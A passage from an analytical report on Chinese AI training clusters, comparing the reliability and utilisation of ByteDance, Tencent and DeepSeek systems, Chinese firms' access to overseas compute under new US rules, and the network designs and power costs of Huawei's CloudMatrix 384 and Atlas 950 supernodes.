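The published speed supports the claim. The cluster processed 1.98 million tokens per second, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to 2.08 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the chips were A100s, which Nvidia rates at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the cluster's peak was 3.83 × 10¹⁸ and it ran at 54% of that. The small difference from the claimed figure is probably due to operations that the six-operation estimate leaves out.

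But some of the gain came from changing the model and how it was trained. In a test on 256 chips, ByteDance's changes raised MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%, a gain of 17.6 percentage points. Overlapping communication with computation added 6.2 points, changes to the model's design added 5.6, and training on more text per step added 3.0. Changes to a model's design or training can make it worse, and ByteDance checked for this only on a much smaller model, with 13 billion parameters.

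Other improvements came from tracing the causes of slowdowns. About 0.5% of the machines passed the usual tests but ran markedly slower than the rest, and removing slow machines raised MFU by about 0.7%. Utilisation also fell gradually during long runs. The engineers traced this partly to the software's routine clearing of unused memory, which delayed different machines at different moments and made all the others wait. ByteDance also cut the time needed to set up communication among 2,048 chips at the start of a job from 1,047 seconds with the standard software to under five.

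DeepSeek went further in fitting the model to the hardware. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on only 2,048 H800s, which have slower links between chips than the H100 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The model has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", meaning that each token passes through only about 37 billion of them. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

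MFU doesn't measure skill at reducing the number of operations a model needs. A team that needs a tenth of the operations for a model of similar quality gains more than it could by raising its MFU. Any rival can make the same saving, because DeepSeek published the design.

A mixture of experts needs more communication because each token's data has to travel to experts on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers split the work into two batches, so that one computes while the other's data is in transit. Even so, Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 400-gigabit connections between chips, DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user. With the links inside Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical and already assume nearly ideal software, so better programming cannot close the eighteenfold gap.

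Scheduling also affects how much the chips are used. *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that Tencent's chips used less power between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., when fewer people were using its models. Tencent offers customers cheap rates to train at night, which helps keep the chips in use.

### Designing the network

In 2021, the team that became DeepSeek built a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips at about half the usual price. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, explain that the team used a cheaper version of the chip that fits standard server slots. Each server had one network card instead of the nine in Nvidia's own server. The engineers also divided the network into two zones and let only one pair of servers communicate across zones at a time. Their design needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a cluster of Nvidia's servers.

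Each server cost 60% as much as Nvidia's and used 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. Its chips ran at 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's server in tests of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. Those tests don't measure how well the chips communicate, which is where the designers saved money. The cluster suited the smaller models of 2021, but when large language models arrived, the team had to add direct links between pairs of chips.

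Alibaba's HPN network, from 2024, can keep a training run going when a switch or optical module fails. In an ordinary design, each network card connects to one switch, so such a failure cuts off the server and stops the run. HPN connects each card's two ports to different switches, so a failure halves the card's bandwidth and the run can continue at a lower speed. HPN also joins about 15,000 chips with only two layers of switches, which leaves fewer places where traffic can pile up.

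Tencent's Astral network uses the same dual connection on a larger scale. Each server has eight numbered chips, and AI traffic runs mostly between chips with the same number in different servers. Tencent therefore connects those chips through the same switches, which lets it put 64,000 chips in one section of the network, called a pod. Eight pods would hold 512,000 chips.

Meng and colleagues attribute the size partly to China's limited access to chips. The chips that Nvidia could sell to China performed far worse than its best, so Tencent planned to use up to half a million of them.

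Tencent also kept full bandwidth between pods, which Alibaba and ByteDance chose not to do. The benefit to a single training run is small. Reducing that bandwidth slowed the heaviest kind of exchange by up to 52%, but slowed training by at most 3%, because most of the communication ran at the same time as computation. Tencent still paid for full bandwidth because mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on these exchanges, and because customers who rent chips often get chips spread across pods.

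Placing a job well can save bandwidth without new equipment. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues) describes a way to do this for runs on more than 9,600 chips, by matching the job's communication pattern to the network's layout.

Tencent also studied training across data centres hundreds of kilometres apart. With about 1,000 chips, efficiency hardly fell until the connection between sites had less than a sixteenth of the bandwidth within each site. This is encouraging for firms with several large sites, but not for efforts to combine China's many small, mismatched centres.

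### Finding the fault and restarting

ByteDance's MegaScale system monitors servers through "heartbeats", short messages that each server sends at regular intervals. If a server reports an error or stops sending heartbeats, the system pauses the run and tests all the machines. It then replaces the faulty ones and restarts from the latest checkpoint. One production run on more than 10,000 chips restarted over 100 times in several weeks. The system handled more than 90% of the faults automatically and took less than ten minutes on average to detect and diagnose a failure. Training made progress for over 90% of the time.

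ByteRobust, the later system that Wan and colleagues describe, is designed to remove a suspect machine quickly and diagnose it afterwards. This is most useful when a run hangs without an error message. Hangs made up about 10% of the incidents ByteDance recorded across all its training jobs in three months. Standard software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting a hang, and in one case engineers then needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause by hand.

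When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on each machine. Most healthy machines are at the same point, so the system finds those at a different point and removes the whole group they belong to. On a 9,600-chip cluster, this typically means removing eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Setting aside the six or seven healthy machines takes about 0.6% of the cluster out of use for a while, which wastes much less computing time than leaving the whole cluster idle during a long diagnosis.

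Some chips keep running but produce wrong numbers, and the errors spread to every other chip the next time the chips exchange results. In ByteDance's experience, Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of such cases. As a last resort, ByteRobust repeats part of the training on small groups of machines. Suppose machine 13 is faulty in a set of 24 numbered 0 to 23. The system first divides them into six groups of four neighbours, and the error appears in the group 12 to 15. It then regroups them so that each group contains every sixth machine, and the error appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough if only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is usually the case.

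To restart quickly, ByteRobust keeps spare machines ready with the software already loaded. ByteDance estimates that four spares are enough for a cluster of 1,024 machines in 99% of cases. The system also saves a checkpoint after every training step and keeps a copy in the memory of a machine in another group, so a copy survives if one whole group is removed. In tests this slowed training by less than 1%. Engineers also change the program often during a run. On 16,384 chips, ByteRobust could install a new version and resume in 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for a complete restart.

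ByteDance used this system to train a model of more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Nvidia chips for three months, and the run made progress up to 97% of the time. A rate of 97% gives nearly 8% more training than a rate of 90%, equivalent to adding about 750 chips.

Smaller teams have reported even higher figures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the phone maker Vivo, gives 99% for a cluster of thousands of chips. This is easier to achieve than on a larger cluster, where failures are more frequent. If each chip fails once every five years, a 2,000-chip cluster would have a failure about every 22 hours, and a ten-minute recovery each time would waste less than 1% of the time.

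Tencent's monitoring system compares records from every layer, from the training program down to the cables. A year after Tencent introduced it, the average time to find the cause of a hang had fallen by a factor of up to 25, from days to minutes. But the system couldn't diagnose some faults. In one run on 8,000 chips, a hang left no useful error message and disappeared whenever the engineers used fewer chips, so they couldn't narrow down the cause by testing half the cluster at a time. Several dozen experts spent 26 hours replacing and rebooting machines in batches. They eventually suspected a recent update to Nvidia's driver, and Nvidia's experts confirmed that this was the cause.

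That episode shows how much Chinese engineers have relied on foreign support, as well as foreign chips, to run their clusters. MegaScale's switches contain Broadcom chips, Fire-Flyer's network came from Nvidia, and both ByteDance and Tencent use Nvidia's diagnostic tools. An operator that moves to Chinese chips has to get some of this support from another supplier.

### Comparison with a Western run

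*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) includes figures for a Western training job on about 32,000 chips. The job made progress 95% to 97% of the time, roughly the same as ByteDance's run, but with more than three times as many chips. It was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers each day, or once every 2.6 hours at eight chips per server.

ByteDance's clusters seem about as reliable. Excluding planned restarts, Wan and colleagues list 155 failures in the three-month run and 94 in a one-month run on the same cluster. That is about 0.18 and 0.33 failures a day per 1,000 chips, compared with 0.29 in the Western job.

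The Western team probably recovered faster. ByteDance lost about 3% of three months, or 65 hours, to 175 interruptions, including planned ones, an average of 22 minutes each. The Western job lost 43 to 72 minutes a day to about nine daily interruptions, or five to eight minutes each. The comparison is rough because the two teams may define progress differently, and a few long stoppages could account for much of ByteDance's average. ByteRobust usually dealt with CUDA errors, the most frequent incidents, in 93 seconds once it had located the fault, but cases in which the model's numbers became invalid took more than an hour on average.

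Utilisation is hard to compare. ByteDance reports the MFU of its recent production runs only as improvements of 25% and 58% over their own starting points. A direct comparison with MegaScale's 55.2% would also be unfair. An H100 has more than three times the 16-bit peak of an A100, but the network connection for each chip only doubled between MegaScale and Astral. Faster chips therefore spend more of their time waiting, and an equally skilled team will usually report a lower MFU on them.

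Statistics on the causes of failure are also hard to compare. Tencent attributes 32% of its faults to server setup and only 4% to chips and memory. In the Western job, the chips' high-bandwidth memory alone caused 23% of interruptions. Tencent rents servers to customers who install their own software, so its figures may reflect what those customers do more than the quality of its hardware or staff.

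All these numbers come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to write about a cluster that never worked. Leading academic conferences accepted the MegaScale, ByteRobust and Astral papers, which gives some assurance about the methods, but no reviewer could repeat a run on 10,000 chips. The detailed accounts of mistakes, such as Tencent's 26-hour search and the wiring errors its staff made while installing the network, make the papers more believable.

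There is strong evidence that the best Chinese teams can run clusters of about 10,000 imported chips at close to the international standard, but much weaker evidence that they can do the same with clusters ten times larger.

### The largest documented cluster

The answer depends on what counts as one cluster. Tencent had connected 128,000 chips by 2025, but the chips served many customers, and the largest single job that Meng and colleagues describe used about 8,000. The table compares the main published examples. Its last column uses Nvidia's ratings for each type of chip.

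| Source | Chips | What the team ran | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 128,000, several types possible | Many separate jobs | Unknown |
| Wan and colleagues | 16,384 L20 | Tests of restarting and checkpoints | 2,000 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 12,288 Ampere | Speed test on a 175-billion-parameter model | 3,900 |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 Hopper | Three months of production training | 9,600 |
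| Zhao and colleagues | 2,048 H800 | Training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,000 |

The largest single job by number of chips is ByteDance's test on 16,384 L20s. The 9,600-chip production run had almost five times as much computing power because its chips were much more powerful. They had 80 gigabytes of memory each, which suggests that they were H100s or H800s rather than the slower H20. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) cites ByteScale, a 2025 system for training on very long texts with more than 12,000 chips. If those chips were also H100s or H800s, that run would be the largest by computing power.

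The largest documented Chinese training job therefore used around 10,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the size of the Western run on 32,000 chips. xAI had already assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips when ByteDance published its results. Chinese companies may have run larger jobs without describing them. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, along with Google, xAI and Meta, as having clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips, but don't give a figure for each company.

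ByteDance's methods might work on a larger cluster. If ByteDance could still recover from each failure in 93 seconds with 100,000 chips that each failed once in five years, the cluster would lose less than 6% of its time. Its tests offer some support, since the time to install a new program rose only from 46 to 65 seconds as the cluster grew from 2,048 to 16,384 chips. But hangs and silent errors take longer to resolve, and Tencent's driver fault shows that some problems appear only above a certain size. Engineers usually discover such problems by running a cluster that large, so they need enough chips to build one.

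### Chinese firms abroad

Chinese companies can use better chips outside China than they can import. Their use of those chips is some evidence of their skill, but how strong that evidence is depends on who built and runs the site.

Chinese firms operate relatively few of the world's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which accounted for 5% of total investment, while projects operated by American companies accounted for 48%. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the Chinese share of investment rounded to zero.

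These shares even include sites in China, though the researchers believe they missed many Chinese projects because public information was scarce. Chinese operators were most prominent in countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Running a cloud service there takes skill, but it is little evidence that an operator can run a frontier AI cluster.

Leasing is far more important. According to Everlyn and colleagues, China's largest internet companies will double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, which implies that they lease around 2 GW now. If those 2 GW were filled with recent Nvidia chips at the density of Microsoft's Atlanta site, they would hold about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the estimated stock of Chinese-designed chips in China. The true number is probably much lower, because some halls are still empty and others contain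 ordinary servers.

A Chinese tenant that installs and runs its own servers in a leased hall shows the same skills ByteDance showed with its clusters, but this isn't evidence that the tenant could have built the site.

Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, and Everlyn and colleagues count these chips separately. The provider usually designs the network and replaces broken machines, while the Chinese team writes the training program and decides how to divide the work among the chips. A good model trained this way is evidence that the team can use a cluster well, but very little evidence that it can build or maintain one.

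Foreign sites would be the natural place for Chinese engineers to learn to run Nvidia's newest equipment. The published papers deal mostly with Ampere and Hopper chips in eight-chip servers. It is unclear from them how well the same teams would manage liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, where one fault can affect many more chips at once.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Earlier American controls let Chinese companies legally use chips they could not import. A laboratory in Beijing could rent an Nvidia cluster in another country and send its programs and data over the internet. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence to supply such data centres with advanced chips.

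The rule puts pressure on landlords and cloud companies as well as on Chinese firms. An owner that wants a steady supply of Nvidia chips has a reason to turn away large Chinese customers, even if it might eventually get a licence. How much computing Chinese firms lose will depend on which licences the department grants and how well it can find out who is using a data centre. In December 2026 it was too early to measure either.

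The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a forecast for the worst case.

Without overseas computing, Moonshot would need twice as long to produce each model, even with the same engineers. If its pace depends mainly on computing, this implies that about half of its supply is abroad, compared with an estimated 30% for Chinese AI computing in general.

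## How does Huawei build large systems from weaker chips?

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them with a faster network. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about a third of the peak performance of Nvidia's Blackwell, and export controls prevent Huawei from closing that gap through better manufacturing. The company has worked on the network technology, which it calls UnifiedBus, since 2019, as its rotating chairman Eric Xu explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025).

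Three weak chips can replace one strong chip only if they can share its work. With weaker chips, engineers have to split each layer of a model into more pieces, and the network has to carry more data.

Huawei launched its first large supernode, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, in March 2025. CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service Huawei runs on it, but Huawei's engineers often use that name for the hardware too.

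### Inside CloudMatrix 384

The best description of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by Zuo, Lin and colleagues at Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow (2025). The system's basic unit is a server, or node, with eight Ascend 910C chips, four of Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold four nodes each, which makes 384 Ascend chips and 192 Kunpeng processors. Another four racks contain only switches.

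The network has two levels of switches. At the first level, seven switch chips in each node connect its 12 processors. Each of these chips also has one link to each of 16 switch chips at the second level. A message to another node passes through a switch in the sending node, one at the second level, and one in the destination node.

Each node therefore has 7 × 16 = 112 outgoing links, and the 48 nodes together have 5,376. These links fill every port on the second level's 112 switch chips, which have 48 ports each. A node's outgoing links can carry as much data as its processors can send. This makes the network non-blocking, meaning that however the processors are paired, all the pairs can exchange data at full speed at the same time.

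The number of ports also limits the system to 384 chips. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for each node, so a larger system would need switches with more ports, a third level of switches or a different layout. A system of 192 or 288 chips would also fill its switches and would cost the same per chip.

Published accounts disagree about whether the system uses copper. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, describes it as entirely optical, with no copper, while Epoch AI reports copper within each rack and optics between racks. The layout described by Zuo and colleagues resolves most of the disagreement. All the second-level switches are in the four switch racks, so UnifiedBus traffic between two nodes in the same rack has to leave the rack and come back. The only UnifiedBus links that stay inside a rack are the electrical ones on each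 node's circuit board. SemiAnalysis is therefore right about the cables between nodes, and Epoch AI is right only if "within each rack" means within a node.

The number of optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back, fits this reading. Patel and colleagues put the total at 6,912 and say that most serve the scale-up network. They also give 14 per Ascend chip, which comes to 5,376. The other 1,536, or four per chip, are presumably for the scale-out network.

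CloudMatrix has three separate networks, which Huawei calls planes.

| Plane | What it connects | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedBus | All Ascend chips and Kunpeng processors in the supernode | Splitting a model across chips; sharing memory |
| RDMA | Ascend chips in different supernodes | Training across supernodes; handing over work between groups of chips |
| VPC | The supernode and the rest of the data centre | Storage, management and outside users |

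RDMA, or remote direct memory access, is a standard way for machines in a cluster to access each other's memory. The VPC plane is ordinary Ethernet. Huawei kept these two planes separate from UnifiedBus so that the system would work with existing data-centre equipment and software, and plans to merge them later.

Within a supernode, software can treat the memory of all the chips as one pool, because each chip's memory has its own range in a single set of addresses. A program on one chip can add part of another chip's memory to its own address table and then read or write it much like local memory. With RDMA, the other machine first has to register that memory with its network card and send a key. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that preparing memory for access takes about a ninth as long on UnifiedBus as with RDMA. Small transfer engines inside each Ascend chip then move the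 data in pieces of up to a few hundred kilobytes, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

The pool also includes the memory of the Kunpeng processors. Zuo and colleagues give the example of eight groups of chips that all need the same 671-billion-parameter model. If each group fetches its own copy from cloud storage, they share the connection and wait about 2,560 seconds. With the shared pool, the system fetches one copy and the wait falls to about 320 seconds. Once the model is in the pool, a group can load it in about five seconds. Huawei presents these times as illustrative.

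The same paper also reports that bandwidth between two nodes is less than 3% lower than inside one, and that the delay is less than a microsecond longer. Hu and colleagues, some of whom also work for Huawei, measured a larger difference. Two chips in the same node exchanged data at 170 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with a delay of 0.7 microseconds. For chips in different nodes, the figures were 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds, so the bandwidth was 12% lower and the delay three times as long. The two teams may not have tested the same operation. By either measurement, bandwidth is far more even than in an Nvidia cluster, where a chip can send 900 GB/s to others in its NVL72 rack but only 100 GB/s beyond it.

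This evenness suits mixture-of-experts models, because a token's experts may be on any chip. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 Ascend chips, each with two processors, and put one expert on each of the 320 processors. On servers with eight chips, most of the traffic to experts would have to use the slower scale-out network. Huawei was partly lucky, because it began designing CloudMatrix before such models became common.

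### Computing per watt

The table compares CloudMatrix with one GB200 NVL72, the Blackwell rack Nvidia was selling when CloudMatrix appeared. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak performance | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory on the AI chips | 49 terabytes | about 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
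| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | about 580 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | over 400 kilowatts | over 100 kilowatts | 4.1 |

CloudMatrix does 1.7 times as much computing as the NVL72 but uses about 4.1 times as much power, so it needs about 2.4 times as much power for the same amount of computing. Patel and colleagues give 2.5 in their text and 2.6 in their subtitle, and some other sources give 2.3. The differences are probably due to slightly different estimates of power. For instance, the figure would be 2.3 if CloudMatrix used 3.9 times as much power as the NVL72.

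Most of the deficit comes from each chip's lower performance. An Ascend 910C, including its share of the network, uses about 77% as much power as a Blackwell chip but has only 31% of the peak performance.

A Chinese owner may be able to afford the extra power. To match one gigawatt of NVL72 racks, a CloudMatrix site would need about 2.4 gigawatts. At Ulanqab's price of 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the additional 1.4 gigawatts would cost about 4.4 billion yuan ($650 million) a year, plus cooling. If land and buildings cost a fifth of the American level of $12 billion per gigawatt, the larger site would also add about $3.4 billion in construction and land costs. Both sums are much smaller than the roughly $26 billion per gigawatt that a typical American site spends on servers and networks.

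Nvidia's chips are harder to replace. CloudMatrix needs 384 Huawei chips to reach the peak performance of 120 Blackwell chips. A customer who could buy 384 Blackwell chips would have 960 petaflops, more than three times as much, although the chips would be linked in separate groups of up to 72. Huawei can build a larger supernode than Nvidia's, but linking more chips together doesn't increase China's total computing power.

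### Why the Atlas 950 is a different kind of machine

Huawei took the same strategy further with CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, accepting a lower peak per chip in return for a much faster network. The system has up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 128 for computing and 32 for communications. Each chip has 2.5 times the network bandwidth of the earlier 910C. Its peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about one petaflop, compared with 1.5 for the 910C, though the two use different number formats. Huawei also made the processors inside the chip smaller, which Epoch AI attributes to the difficulty of making large ones without defects at SMIC.

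According to Epoch AI, Huawei can no longer build a non-blocking network at this size and instead uses a hierarchy called UB-Mesh. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 64 chips connected as a grid of eight rows and eight columns, with each row on its own circuit board. Each chip has a direct link to the seven others in its row and the seven others in its column. Every chip can also forward data, so each one reaches the remaining 49 through one intermediate chip.

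Sixteen racks form a second grid, with four rows and four columns. Each rack links directly to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. This group of racks, called a pod, has 1,024 chips. Large switches connect eight pods into a system of 8,192 chips.

Where two chips sit matters little in CloudMatrix but a great deal in UB-Mesh. Each UB-Mesh chip has 72 lanes for sending data, and by default only 16 of them carry traffic out of the rack, for a total of 1,024 per rack. The six direct links to other racks use 128 lanes each, or 768 in total. That appears to leave 256 for the switches between pods, or four per chip.

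| Level | Chips | Lanes per chip that reach beyond the level below | Share of the chip's lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 64 | 72 | 100% |
| Pod | 1,024 | 16 | 22% |
| Full system | 8,192 | about 4 | about 6% |

If Huawei kept these proportions in the Atlas 950, each chip could send one terabyte per second in total but only about 56 GB/s to other pods, less than the 100 GB/s that an Nvidia chip can send outside its rack. The outer levels of the Atlas 950 would then be closer to an ordinary scale-out network than the word "supernode" suggests. However, Huawei may have divided the bandwidth differently.

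Huawei's published figures are not enough to confirm or refute this estimate. Xu gave the interconnect bandwidth of the Atlas 950 as 16 petabytes per second, which is just 8,192 chips multiplied by two terabytes per second, counting both directions. This is the total of what each chip can exchange with the network, called its injection bandwidth, and it is little guide to how much data the links deeper in the network can carry.

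Bisection bandwidth is a better measure of the system's main links. It is the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the system, divided so that the total is as low as possible. If the Atlas 950 were non-blocking, the 4,096 chips in one half could each send one terabyte per second to the other half, or about 4.1 petabytes per second in each direction. With four lanes per chip between pods, the total would be about 0.23 petabytes per second in each direction. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither the bisection bandwidth nor the pairwise bandwidth, which is the speed available between two particular chips.

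Low bandwidth at the outer levels may do little harm if little traffic travels that far. Liao and colleagues analysed the training of a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters. Sharing the arithmetic of each layer among chips produced 53% of the traffic, and splitting long texts among chips produced another 44%. Both kinds of traffic can usually stay within a small group of neighbouring chips. Combining the results from separate copies of the model, which often requires sending data over long distances, produced only 1.3%.

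In a simulation of training on 8,192 chips, a system with the grid of direct links inside each rack reached 93% to 96% of the speed of one in which switches connected all the chips in a rack. Replacing the switches between racks with direct links reduced speed by less than a further 1%. The design needed 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, and the network's share of the total cost fell from 67% to 20%.

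These results come from Huawei's own simulator and internal prices, although the team checked the simulator against prototype hardware. The choice of models may also have favoured UB-Mesh, because the simulated mixture-of-experts models had 16 or 32 experts, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 per layer. A model with more experts is usually spread over more chips, so a larger share of the traffic would leave the rack. Liao and colleagues describe ways to handle such models but give no measurements for them.

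### Deployed systems and announced ones

Only the 384-chip system has been documented in wide use. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers by September 2025, according to Xu. If all were full size, they contained at least 115,000 chips, or roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. The table converts Huawei's peak figures for its main systems to H100-equivalents.

| System | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents | Status |
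|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 (CloudMatrix 384) | 384 | 300 | In use since 2025 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 | 265,000 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 15,000 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Over 1 million | 1 million | Due in the fourth quarter of 2027 |

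A SuperCluster consists of many SuperPoDs on a scale-out network. The Atlas 950 version has 64.

Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei took the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to the MWC trade fair in Barcelona. Huawei showed it again at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. These displays show that Huawei has built the hardware, but not that any customer is running 8,192 chips as one system, which is much harder than exhibiting a few cabinets.

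The SuperCluster seems further off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs, but a SuperCluster needs 64. Xu predicted in 2025 that the SuperCluster would be the world's most powerful computing cluster. Even if Huawei had delivered one on time, it would have had about a quarter of the computing power now at Abilene.

The Ascend 960 is supposed to have twice the computing power of the 950, and its SuperPoD would have nearly twice as many chips as the Atlas 950. But the planned total bandwidth of 34 petabytes per second is 2.2 terabytes per second for each chip, only about 10% more than in the Atlas 950. Each unit of computing power would therefore have little more than half as much bandwidth, so programs would have to either exchange less data or keep even more of their traffic local.

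Other Chinese companies are following the same strategy. Almost every major computing vendor at the Shanghai conference, including Lenovo and the supercomputer maker Sugon, showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* reported that several Chinese chip companies also planned to release their own. Alibaba has one too. China Daily called Sugon's Dawning 8000 the first AI supercluster of 100,000 cards made in China. The 100,000 figure isn't comparable with the 8,192 chips of an Atlas 950, because a supercluster can contain many separate supernodes and the cards may differ in power from Huawei's chips.

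Chinese companies didn't invent the large supernode. Google's TPU v4 pod joined 4,096 AI chips, as *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) notes. Xu described the 384-chip Atlas 900 A3 as the largest SuperPoD in the world, which is true only if the definition excludes Google's pod.

### What the larger network costs

Nvidia announced a similar design before Huawei did, a group of 256 H100s, in 2022. According to Patel and colleagues, it dropped the plan because the optical modules and two levels of switches made the system too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those disadvantages because it had no stronger chip.

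If the 6,912 optical modules in CloudMatrix lasted 50 years on average, one would still fail about every 63 hours. Each node has 112 links to the second level and can keep running at a slightly lower speed if it loses one.

Liao and colleagues estimate that a network connecting 8,192 chips entirely through switches would have 633 failures a year, or one every 13.8 hours, with 574 of them in optical links. They expect only 89 a year with UB-Mesh, or one every 98.5 hours. But that count includes fewer than two optical failures a year. UB-Mesh keeps 7% of the optical modules, so it should have about 40. With that correction, it would have a failure about every 69 hours, which is still five times the interval for the switched network.

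The Atlas 950 will probably need more optical parts than the design by Liao and colleagues, which uses electrical cables between neighbouring racks. Xu said that optical links would join all the Atlas 950's cabinets. He also said that Huawei had made these links 100 times more reliable and that they could switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault, too quickly to affect a running program. Huawei's engineers have long experience with optical telecommunications networks, so a large improvement in reliability is plausible, but Xu gave no failure records to support the 100-fold figure.

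A large supernode is also harder to program. On CloudMatrix, the same small cores that do part of a model's arithmetic also move data between chips. Hu and colleagues found that reaching 95% of the network's peak speed took 24 of the 48 small cores on each processor. Engineers can overlap communication with computation on CloudMatrix, as ByteDance did on Nvidia chips, but both then need the same small cores at the same time.

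The best way to exchange data also depends on how much is being sent. In Hu and colleagues' tests, sending small messages directly to every other chip was up to 4.5 times faster than passing them around a ring, but the ring was better above 16 megabytes. Their communication software accounts for these differences and uses a separate engine for more of the transfers. It sped up common exchanges by up to 1.6 times, so Huawei's customers had been getting much less from the network than it could deliver.

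The problem grows with every level of the hierarchy. In *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026), the Huawei engineer Liao Heng, who also led the work on UB-Mesh, proposes a general method for programming such machines. He starts from a standard model of parallel computing in which all processors work on their own data, exchange results and wait for each other before the next step. He applies these three stages separately at every level, so chips in one rack can go through many rounds before they need anything from another rack.

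The method works if a problem divides into smaller problems of the same kind that exchange little data. Matrix multiplication is a good example. Doubling the width of a square block requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much data movement, so communication takes a smaller share of the time for larger blocks. Searching a network of irregular connections is harder to divide this way because each part may need data from any other part. Liao recommends keeping such tasks inside one supernode.

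Liao argues for the design but doesn't measure how well programs run on it. Liao also writes that UnifiedBus has cut the round-trip time between processors from tens of microseconds to around 100 nanoseconds, which can't apply to the whole machine. Light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 metres in that time, so the processors could be at most 10 metres apart. The Atlas 950 takes up about 1,000 square metres, and Xu gives its delay as 2.1 microseconds.

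### Why Nvidia has less need of large groups

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia in scale-up networks. They argue that building large systems from weaker chips suits China, which makes its own networking equipment and has enough electricity to run less efficient machines. Epoch AI also considers large systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area, but says there are too few results from real workloads to conclude that better systems make up for the weaker chips. This caution is reasonable because Huawei's lead is clearest in the number of chips per supernode, which reflects a design choice as much as technical ability.

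Nvidia could join thousands of chips too, but it would gain less. Its B300 chip has a peak of 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with two for the Ascend 950. A rack of 72 B300s therefore has the peak performance of about 486 Ascend 950s. Work that Huawei must spread over several racks can fit into one Nvidia rack, where short copper cables are enough and every chip can communicate with every other at full speed.

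A group of thousands of chips would give Nvidia the same optics, power and software problems that Huawei has. It would also be hard to manufacture, since Nvidia had trouble producing even its first 72-chip Blackwell racks. Nvidia instead uses software to keep the heaviest communication inside the rack and accepts that bandwidth drops by a factor of nine outside it.

Nvidia's groups are also growing. Epoch AI lists a 576-chip Nvidia system for 2028, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks, and says the following generation could connect 1,152 chips. By then Huawei will have had several years of experience with optical links between racks, but if both companies keep to their plans, its individual chips will be further behind Nvidia's than they are today.

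## How well do clusters of Chinese chips train and serve models?

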